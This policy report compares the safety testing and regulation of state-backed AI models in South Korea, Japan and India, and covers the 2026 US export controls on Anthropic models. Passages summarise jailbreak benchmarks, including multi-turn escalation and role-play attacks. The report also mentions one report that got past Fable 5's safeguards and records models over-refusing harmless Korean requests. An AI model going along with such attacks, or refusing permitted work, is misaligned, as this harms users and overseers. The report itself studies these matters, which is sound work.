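LG built KGC-Safety from 226 categories of risk, with ten test items for each. About 40% of the 2,260 items are plain requests. The rest are split equally among attempts to trick the model, longer conversations and items in several languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each answer is safe. K-EXAONE passed 96.1% of the items, failing about 88, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b passed 92.5%. On WildJailbreak, a public test that LG did not write, gpt-oss-120b scored 98.2 and K-EXAONE scored 89.9.

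K-EXAONE 2.0 failed only about five of the 2,260 items, so the test can measure almost no further progress. LG dropped WildJailbreak from the new model card and added ROK-FORTRESS, an outside test on which the first K-EXAONE scored only 60.9. The gap between 96.1 and 60.9 is a good reason to distrust a near-perfect score on a developer's own test, though it is inexact because the two tests score answers differently.

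K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5 on ROK-FORTRESS, a large improvement. However, the test came out in May 2026, two months before the model, so LG could have trained it on similar prompts. That training would make the model safer against those prompts, but the score would overstate how well it handles new ones.

SK Telecom's test is smaller and more demanding. Its annotators and participants in a company event wrote 224 Korean prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In 78% of them, the user builds up to the harmful request over several messages, and the longest conversation has 78 messages. GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded.

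| Model | Attacks that succeeded without reasoning | Attacks that succeeded with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 66.1% | 40.6% |

A.X K2 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and reasoning made it much easier to attack. Attacks succeeded on 30 of the 57 prompts about malicious use when the model reasoned, compared with 9 when it answered directly. SK Telecom's main capability scores come from the reasoning mode, so that mode's 33.9% is the fairer figure to compare with them. Reasoning made GLM-5.1 harder to attack. SK Telecom suggests the effect depends on how a model's safety behaviour is divided between its reasoning and its final answer.

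The sample is too small for close comparisons. With reasoning, A.X K2 resisted only 15 more attacks than GLM-5.1, and some of that difference could be chance. The judge also counted an attack as failed if the answer did not follow the user's instructions, so a less competent model could look safer.

The improvement over A.X K1 is too large to be due to chance. But people who downloaded A.X K1 can keep using it, even though about two-thirds of the attacks on it succeeded when it was reasoning.

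### An outside test of four Korean models

The most informative evidence comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the American company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It tested 14 models, including K-EXAONE, Upstage's first Solar Open, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Kakao's Kanana 2.

The test has 1,235 tasks. Of these, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 382 crime, 370 political violence, and 94 leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. Experts wrote the harmful prompts using tricks such as role-play. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, used to check whether a model also refuses reasonable requests.

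For each task, the judges answer up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains a particular kind of harmful content. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, depending on how dangerous the content would be. A safe refusal scores zero. For any other response:

risk = total weight of the questions answered "yes" ÷ total weight of all the questions

Suppose a task has six questions with weights of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 12. A response that contains one item of weight 1 and one of weight 2 scores 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The model's overall score is its average across all tasks, so lower is safer. (LG's model card uses a scale on which higher is safer.)

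Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk scores. Solar Open was in a middle group with two OpenAI models. K-EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 had notably higher scores, as did DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The experts had refined many of the prompts against American models, which if anything should have made the attacks less effective on Korean ones.

The judges were three AI models that decided by majority vote: HyperCLOVA X, OpenAI's o4-mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2. All three were also among the models tested, though none could decide a verdict alone. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts. When Lee and colleagues compared possible judges, they found that the weapons tasks, where mistakes matter most, were the hardest to judge accurately.

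Each task also came in several versions, to separate the effect of language from that of the setting. For example, a request about an American institution could appear in English or Korean, and the institution could be replaced with a Korean one. Earlier studies had often found that models were more likely to comply with a harmful request when it was translated. In these tests, 12 of the 14 models had lower risk scores in Korean than in English on tasks without a national setting. The average drop was about 10 points.

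Part of this drop probably came from the way the experts wrote the attacks. They had perfected many of them in English, and translation may have spoiled the tricks. When the researchers removed the tricks and simply asked for the harmful content, models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the language made little overall difference. The results still varied by type of model:

| Models | Change in compliance when the plain request was in Korean |
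|---|---|
| Five closed American models | 4.5 points lower on average |
| Five open-weight models from outside South Korea | 6.0 points higher on average |
| HyperCLOVA X | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open | Almost no change |

Some of the models' extra caution in Korean was indiscriminate, since they also refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as many.

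### The case for local safety work

These results support an argument for national models. A Korean agency that wants to run a model on its own servers may find that foreign open-weight models are less safe in Korean than in English. None of the four Korean models had that problem with plain requests.

Local developers also test for harms that foreign ones may not think of. LG based its risk categories on international documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and added South Korea's legal, social and cultural conditions, according to LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust*. In one example, which would be unlikely to appear in a test translated from English, the user claims that people who fled North Korea are not really citizens and asks how the law should treat them differently. LG counts an answer as unsafe if it accepts the false premise.

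The January results suggest that this local knowledge matters. K-EXAONE and gpt-oss-120b both passed 96.9% of the items on general social harms, but on Korean topics K-EXAONE passed 94.3% and gpt-oss-120b passed 86.3%. Some of the Korean topics concern compliance with South Korean law, including the National Security Act's limits on propaganda. A high score on these topics may matter a great deal to a Korean ministry but provide little information about the dangers an international agreement would address.

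The Korean company SK Telecom generated safety examples in English and Korean to reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers. KT (2025), another Korean company, released SafetyGuard, a separate model that blocks harmful responses in real time.

But foreign developers can catch up. In January, LG scored Alibaba's Qwen3 at 66.2 on KGC-Safety, and by July the newer Qwen3.5 had reached 92.0. Qwen3.5 also resisted the attacks in SK Telecom's Korean tests better than A.X K2 did when both models used reasoning. Testing a particular model is therefore a better guide to its safety than its developer's nationality.

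### Few answers about agents

The developers promote their models as agents that can use software and carry out long tasks. Upstage calls Solar Open 2 an "agentic specialist" and explains how to connect it to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In the fine-tuning data for A.X K2, examples of agent work outnumber safety examples by about 21 to 1, although SK Telecom also used safety data in later training.

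The agent benchmarks in these documents measure whether a model completes a task, such as fixing a program or helping a phone company's customer. They don't measure whether it would carry out a harmful task, exceed its permissions or obey malicious instructions hidden on a web page. A model could do well on all these tests and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

One of SK Telecom's accuracy tests, with 836 questions about Korean manufacturing, points to a related weakness. Some questions have no valid answer, and the score gives equal weight to correct answers and to declining when appropriate. A.X K2 scored 69.0%. It still scored 67.8% when a user insisted on a wrong answer, but only 41.4% when a supplied document contained the false claim. That was still the highest score among the six models compared, and Qwen3.5 fell to 7.8%. An agent that relies on false documents this readily could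 act on them even if nobody intended harm.

### What the scores are worth after release

A refusal rate describes a model as its developer released it. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and a filter such as KT's works only if the person running the model keeps it on. For an open-weight model, the refusal rate is therefore less important than what the model could do if it stopped refusing. Developers can measure this by testing how well the model performs dangerous tasks, but the six documents report no such tests.

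ROK-FORTRESS only partly fills this gap. Its score combines a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests and its ability to produce the details, so a model could score well because it refuses or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Only the lack of knowledge would still offer much protection after retraining.

Most of the current models are probably less dangerous because their abilities are limited. The missing tests matter more for models closer to the frontier, and will matter even more if South Korea's planned frontier program succeeds. Developers would then need to run capability tests before publishing the weights, while they could still decide to withhold them.

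Soket released EKA-1 before finishing its training and has promised safety results later. Further training will change the model, so those results may not describe the version people have already downloaded.

Developers of open-weight models elsewhere also leave large gaps in their reporting on safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at five kinds of technical safeguard and found that none of the technical reports it covered mentioned staged deployment, in which a developer widens access step by step, or techniques for tracing where a model came from.

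South Korea plans a cybersecurity model, so its government has a practical reason to start with cyber tests. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would also show how much an outsider could gain by fine-tuning the published weights.

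## What the law requires of the builders

A state-funded developer in South Korea, Japan or India can publish a model of today's size without first testing whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. South Korea has a binding safety law, but its main duties start at a level of training compute that none of the national models has reached. Japan's law requires companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties. India relies on voluntary measures and existing laws.

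### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a comparison of the rules for general-purpose AI in 19 middle powers and the European Union. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in June and July, and checked every rule against its original text. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with risks specific to such systems, such as loss of human control.

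The researchers then divided the documents into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded who had to act, when, and with what legal force. They looked at four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish a country without a rule from one nobody had examined. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

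Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, or 15 if subnational units such as Dubai are not counted. But only 85 of the provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 6 are binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves.

| | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions |
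|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |

The number of binding provisions a country has is a poor guide to what developers must do. All 12 of the UK's come from laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but elsewhere they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a requirement. The Ministry of Science and ICT's English version of the law (2026) titles the article "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". That suggests help with testing more than an obligation to test, which fits their main conclusion better.

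The mapping covers what the rules require on paper and leaves out defence and national security. None of the researchers read Korean well, so they relied on AI translation and an outside expert for the Korean texts. They based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why EU rules cover those areas best.

A bigger limitation of the mapping is its assumption that each country governs models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". That describes South Korea's position towards OpenAI, but not towards SK Telecom or LG, because a government can license and tax its own developers. It can also refuse them chips. The mapping does not cover grant agreements or investment contracts, which may give governments their most direct influence over these companies.

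### South Korea: duties above a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the law's safety duties for the most advanced models a world first. But the EU had already put similar duties into its 2024 AI Act. The National Assembly passed the Korean law knowing it had gaps. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (Park, 2026) recounts that the chairman of the Assembly's legislation committee wanted to pass the bill first and fix any unfinished parts by amendment.

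The decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act sets three conditions for the safety duty, as Schwab and colleagues explain. The model must be trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026), be state of the art, and pose a sufficiently severe risk. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally have extra duties in the EU but fall outside South Korea's safety rules.

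Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere met the Korean compute threshold, though the government expected some to meet it soon. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 had already passed it. Developers often keep their training compute private, so a regulator may not know which models to examine unless it can require developers to disclose their compute.

A developer above the threshold may have to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes an early draft of the detailed safety rules, which the ministry planned to finish before the Act took effect. In late July 2026 the ministry was still consulting on a draft notice for these developers. These details matter because the Act does not name catastrophic risks such as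 biological weapons.

The Act applies to "AI business operators", which include companies, individuals and public bodies. Park notes that the ministry's rules and guidelines assign the safety duty to AI developers. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and the teams in the national competition would also count.

None of the three conditions concerns how a developer distributes its model, and none of the Act's article titles refers to open models. An open-weight model above the threshold would therefore probably face the same duties as a closed one. Those duties would be harder to carry out once other people had copies of the model.

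Before providing a model, a developer below the threshold must still review whether it is "high-impact", as Article 33 requires. High-impact AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in a listed area such as health care, energy supply or loan decisions. Published weights usually won't qualify because they have no fixed use. Someone who offers the model as a hospital tool, however, would have to plan for risks, arrange human oversight and keep records.

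The ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend its activity, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the ministry will fine only companies that ignore an order, and it began with a grace period that it may extend. A suspension order could cost a company far more than the maximum fine, which is less than a thousandth of the 40 billion won the government is spending on six months of chips for each team in its competition.

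### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025 contains no compute threshold, testing duty or penalties. Under Article 7, anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with the government's measures, according to the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The government must issue guidelines that follow international norms, study cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and give advice. One aim listed in Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* is to make Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

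The Act encourages openness at public research institutes. Article 6 directs universities and other AI research bodies to try to spread the results of their work. This covers NII, which publishes the LLM-jp models, and AIST, Noetra's research partner. The Act doesn't direct them to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Companies may still take the guidelines seriously. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The government can also set conditions as a buyer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to fill in check sheets, and calls for verification before release and again after a major model update. Noetra would have to meet these requirements to sell to ministries, but not to give its weights to a robot maker.

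Noetra's clearest legal obligations before releasing weights come from its contract with NEDO and possibly from export-control law. A METI official could also ask it to run safety tests, but could not fine it under the AI Promotion Act if it refused.

### India: voluntary measures and existing law

India has decided not to pass a separate AI law for now. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, set out this approach in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Regulators such as the central bank are to govern the use of AI in their sectors, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The committee argues that existing laws already cover many harms. For example, the data protection act governs the use of personal data in training, and criminal law can be used against people who impersonate others with deepfakes.

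The committee asks developers to follow existing law, adopt voluntary standards, set up a complaints process and publish reports on the risks to people in India. Developers can give sensitive details to regulators in confidence. The committee suggests offering them benefits in return, such as official certification, technical help and venture capital. It advises regulators to avoid requiring approvals or licences unless necessary, but expects some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matures.

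Schwab and colleagues found one binding Indian instrument, a set of 2026 rules for online intermediaries, which does not impose duties on model developers. An Indian developer therefore has no AI-specific safety duty to meet before it publishes weights. Soket could release EKA-1 before its safety results without breaching any such duty.

Regulating how a model is used works best when a known company offers the service. If a bank uses Sarvam-105B to make unfair loan decisions, the central bank can act against the bank. But when a criminal runs the same model at home, the police have to discover the crime and find the person.

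### Light rules now, or duties before release

Governments have a good reason to keep the rules light, because the current models are well behind the frontier and anyone can already download stronger Chinese ones. A test that delayed EKA-1 would probably prevent very little harm, and Soket has few staff to do the work. Park reports that Korean start-ups have also complained about the burden of the AI Basic Act and said they were not ready for it.

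ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticises compute thresholds as blunt and recommends that regulators focus more on how AI performs and less on paperwork. The criticism is fair, since models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in ability. But regulators would have to measure performance to oversee it, and for dangerous skills that requires the tests missing from the developers' reports.

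Foreign companies have pushed for lighter rules too. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government not to require outside certification. It also wanted the high-impact duties to apply to finished systems, not the underlying models. Park says the government considered these views carefully, partly because of its alliance with the United States and the risk of trade disputes.

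The argument for earlier duties is that a developer can fix or withhold a model before release, but cannot recall it afterwards. South Korea's compute threshold will also exclude increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. A Korean team that used as little compute as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro could publish its model without any duty under the Act's main safety article.

Even South Korea's planned frontier model might escape the requirements. The government hopes it will come close to China's best open models. Such a model could pass the compute threshold but fail the "state of the art" condition, depending on how strictly the ministry interprets it. In late 2025, critics called the draft decree too narrow and objected to the delay in penalties (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

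Governments could avoid most of the cost by requiring tests for biological and cyber skills only when a new model is likely to beat the open models people can already download. EKA-1 would be exempt, but a successful Korean frontier model would have to pass the tests before its weights went online.

### One ministry in several roles

South Korea's science ministry chooses the national developers, pays for their chips and scores their models. It also issues orders and fines under the AI Basic Act and plans to buy shares in the companies in its frontier program. The National Information Society Agency, which reports to the ministry, wrote the original draft of the Act and later ran some of the tests in the competition. The government's AI action plan for 2026–2028 lists both securing AI models and reforming AI regulation among its 12 priorities.

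India's technology ministry has a similar mix of roles. The guidelines make it responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, and it runs the IndiaAI Mission, which funds the developers and takes a claim on their shares. At least four of the 11 members of the committee that wrote the guidelines worked for the mission, including its chief executive. The AI Safety Institute, which is supposed to test models for risks, is also part of the mission.

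Japan divides the work more. METI funds Noetra through NEDO, while the AI Promotion Act gives overall coordination to a headquarters under the Cabinet, led by the prime minister. But every minister belongs to the headquarters, and its main job is to promote AI.

Officials in these positions may hesitate to delay a risky release, because a delay could make their program look unsuccessful or reduce the value of the state's shares. For example, if safety tests held up the only Noetra model due in a given year, METI would miss its release target.

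A funding ministry also has some advantages as a regulator. It already receives technical reports and training records that an outside agency would have to request. South Korea's ministry showed it could be strict with a company it was supporting when it disqualified Naver, though it did so because of the model's origin, not its safety.

Moving the tests to a separate institute would reduce the conflict only if the institute could act on the results. Of the evaluation bodies in the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU's AI Office had that power. The safety institutes in South Korea, Japan and India can test and advise but have no enforcement powers of their own.

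### Safety terms in funding contracts

A government could also put safety requirements into its funding contracts, and the developer would agree to them before training began. These requirements could apply to a model of any size, including those below South Korea's threshold. They could also create binding duties in Japan and India without a new law.

The published terms mostly concern money, ownership and delivery. When Canada bought a stake in Cohere, the company agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the government's announcement did not specify any tests. South Korea's competition gave some points for safety, but a team can make up for a low safety score elsewhere, so the score is not a condition of release. Japan's terms for Noetra cover intellectual property, yearly reviews and export controls. The full agreements may contain safety terms that the governments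 have not announced.

A stronger contract could require tests of the model's cyber and biological skills before and after it is fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The developer would send the results to the national safety institute and wait a fixed time before publishing the weights. If the developer broke the agreement, the government could withhold its next payment or allocation of chips, a far heavier penalty than a $20,000 fine. Japan could make the tests part of NEDO's yearly reviews. India's guidelines already propose steering venture capital towards responsible companies, and the Indian government is an investor in Soket and Sarvam.

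These terms would affect only companies that still need the money. Motif has lost its place in South Korea's competition, and Sarvam has raised much more from private investors than from the state. A funding ministry might also waive a requirement that threatened its own schedule. Unless the safety terms were public, other governments could not tell whether it had done so, and the contract would be a weak basis for an international agreement.

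## Why governments build, and what limits they say they would accept

Most of the governments behind these programs say they want to depend less on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, which made the danger of dependence much clearer. Officials in Seoul, Tokyo and New Delhi responded by seeking better access to American models and more capacity of their own. They have said much less about what limits they would accept on the models they pay for.

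### The stated motives

Ha Jung-woo, who coordinates South Korea's AI strategy in a minister-level post, has expressed the fear of losing access to the best models most clearly. On 31 August 2026, Ha warned that export controls on these models could return at any time. "Korea needs to maintain its own capabilities to make frontier AI models", Ha said, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Ha used to head an AI centre at Naver Cloud, which could benefit from such a policy, but also called for a review of whether the national model competition still served its purpose.

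Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, made the industrial case in the weeks before the June order, saying that Japan had to press ahead with AI development or become an "AI colony" (The Standard, *Japan could end up an AI colony if it falls behind*). Matsumoto was defending a bill that would let developers train AI on personal data, including medical and criminal records, without people's consent.

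On 16 July, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave defence as the reason for the planned Korean cybersecurity model. He said that AI makes it easy to find and exploit software flaws, according to Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*. Banks in Japan were worried about sending their source code abroad. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama said on 24 June that Google's data centres in Japan had eased this concern, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

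The language motive is clearest in what the programs build. India's mission backs models for Indian languages, and Noetra's first planned model is meant to understand Japanese. Stanford FSI found that domestic efforts tend to focus on cheaper, multilingual models for markets that others serve poorly.

These motives call for different models. A modest model can serve a neglected language, and a foreign company can keep sensitive data in the country by using a local data centre. But finding software flaws before attackers do may require a model near the frontier, and replacing a frontier model that a foreign government had cut off would require one too. Governments with those two aims would lose the most from a limit on capability.

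### Mythos by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave access to only about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to ORF Middle East, Anthropic then proposed expanding the group to 120, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and the availability of computing power.

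Governments without access to Mythos were alarmed. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank and other bodies on 23 April and described the threat as "unprecedented". On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament that Singapore had no direct access to the model and should not assume it would always get new frontier models early. Germany's central bank asked for European access. The Swiss financial regulator worried instead that uncontrolled availability of such models would itself be a systemic risk.

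Japan obtained access to the model through its finance ministry. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Finance Minister Katayama that access would come in about two weeks, but it took three. On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use the model, and praised the United States for honouring its commitment, according to the Financial Services Agency transcript.

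Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos that day, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). They included Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

### The order of 12 June

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

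On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic could not apply the ban selectively, so it switched off both models for Americans too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order did not affect its other models.

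| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government lets some American operators of critical infrastructure use it again |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; Anthropic still discussing access for foreign partners with the government |
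| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a departure from the department's earlier advice that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. The order required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so allies got no better treatment than anyone else. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these legal grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

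Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

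The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the US government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department can withdraw access again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

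### How Seoul, Tokyo and New Delhi responded

The block did little immediate damage in South Korea. The Korean members of Glasswing had received their login details but had not started using the model, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026). The science ministry discussed countermeasures on 15 June, The Asia Business Daily reported, and the Office of National Security coordinated the response.

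Seoul also moved closer to Anthropic, which had just cut it off. On 18 June, while both models were still offline, Anthropic added details of a memorandum with the Korean government to its Seoul office announcement. Anthropic also planned to give up to 60 Korean researchers free use of Claude and to support AI safety research, according to Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test*.

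In Tokyo, Katayama was as worried about the release as about the block. On 16 June she said Japan had told the United States it was concerned that three days of worldwide availability might have increased the risk of attacks. She had not yet received an official explanation of the order, and asked that Japan be treated "on a most-favored basis" if Washington controlled what information came out, according to the Financial Services Agency transcript. By 24 June she could point to tools from two other American companies, Google and OpenAI, that Japan's largest banks could use, which made Japan less dependent on a single American company. She also expected Mythos back soon.

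India's IT ministry took a similar approach. S Krishnan, its top civil servant, said that India wanted to join Glasswing but could not wait, and was testing critical code with other AI models about 60–70% as capable as Mythos. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) does not explain how the ministry measured this. Gupta also reported in early July that Washington had kept its controls on Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the government had lifted them from both models. India was still asking for access in either case.

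Some Indian business leaders went further than the government. Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys finance chief, proposed a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller open models, including Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models* reported that others, including Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, still thought India should concentrate on applications.

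The national programs predate the block. India's mission dates from 2024, and South Korea's competition was a year old at the time. But the block strengthened the case for spending more, and South Korea announced its much larger frontier program less than four months later.

### Where catastrophic risk comes in

On 17 June, five days after the Fable order, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Stanford University program on technology and geopolitics held a workshop on AI sovereignty with participants from civil society, industry and academia. The Stanford FSI memo, which draws on the workshop and the two organisations' continuing research, concludes that debates on sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic risks. Many governments see AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue agents as remote, or as less urgent than the economy and access to technology. The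 main international reaction to the order was alarm at an American "kill switch", even though the incident had also drawn attention to dangerous capabilities.

The memo is expert judgement, and its organisers did not survey governments. The spring's official statements partly contradict it on cyberattacks. Sitharaman's emergency meeting and Katayama's negotiations were both about attacks on banks, and neither minister treated the danger as remote. But both governments wanted the model for their own defenders, which suggests they saw access to it as the remedy.

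The memo acknowledges that priorities could change if powerful models spread and cause serious harm across borders. National interests might then align better with efforts to reduce the shared danger.

### What they have signed

Companies made the strictest promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, Cohere, Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and no regulator enforces the promise. Naver published a safety framework the next month. No Japanese or Indian company was among the original signatories, and neither were the three companies still leading teams in South Korea's competition.

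Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, but not India, were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. The network helps government testers share methods and run joint exercises, but membership does not oblige a country to stop a model's release.

The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi has far more signatories. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Both the United States and China endorsed it, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). But CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the declaration's principles are voluntary, and they stress respect for national sovereignty.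 The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts it with earlier summits, which put more weight on frontier risks. India shifted the emphasis to development and practical uses.

On 24 June, Finance Minister Katayama came close to stating a position on open weights. Katayama expected the G7 countries to work out an approach in which developers open-source technology where appropriate and offer it as a specialised service where it needs protection. Katayama also wanted to consider how people might misuse open-source products, such as Chinese ones. These were a finance minister's remarks about cybersecurity tools, so they do not settle what Japan would accept for Noetra's weights. They suggest that at least one senior minister would consider treating models differently according to how dangerous they are.

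Japan's government released a draft revision of its national AI plan on 19 June that named Claude Mythos as a cybersecurity risk and called for evaluations of frontier models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four AI Regulatory Tracks in 35 Days* (2026). Evaluations would give officials a basis for withholding a dangerous model, but would not by themselves require officials to withhold it.

### Access in exchange for safety commitments

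The Stanford FSI memo describes a possible bargain, usually called assured access, in which the United States would guarantee a country the use of frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. South Korea or Japan could, for example, promise to test its strongest models before release and keep the weights of dangerous ones private. Even a government content with weaker models for most work might want the best ones for a few jobs, such as defending its banks.

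The memo's first objection is that many governments do not trust American assurances. Bessent kept the promise to Japan, but the June order arrived ten days after Katayama announced it. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek the same treatment as allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Published rules would make access more predictable, but the US government could still override them by imposing controls through private letters.

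Another problem is that the deal works best for countries that have something the United States wants. South Korea has memory chips, and Lim Jong-in of Korea University urged the government to use them to secure access, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models* (2026). The memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Countries without such leverage would have little to offer except the safety commitments themselves. Commitments framed around catastrophe also mean little to governments more worried about jobs and growth.

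The United States might ask for more than safety. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The immediate target was probably a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

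*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* proposes that middle powers bypass Washington and deal directly with American AI companies. They would build data centres quickly, offer the capacity to those companies and demand the same commercial access that American customers get. The companies would then have a reason to lobby against any cut-off. The June episode suggests that such lobbying could help end a cut-off but might not prevent one. Anthropic objected publicly and negotiated the controls away in less than three weeks, but it obeyed the order the day it arrived.

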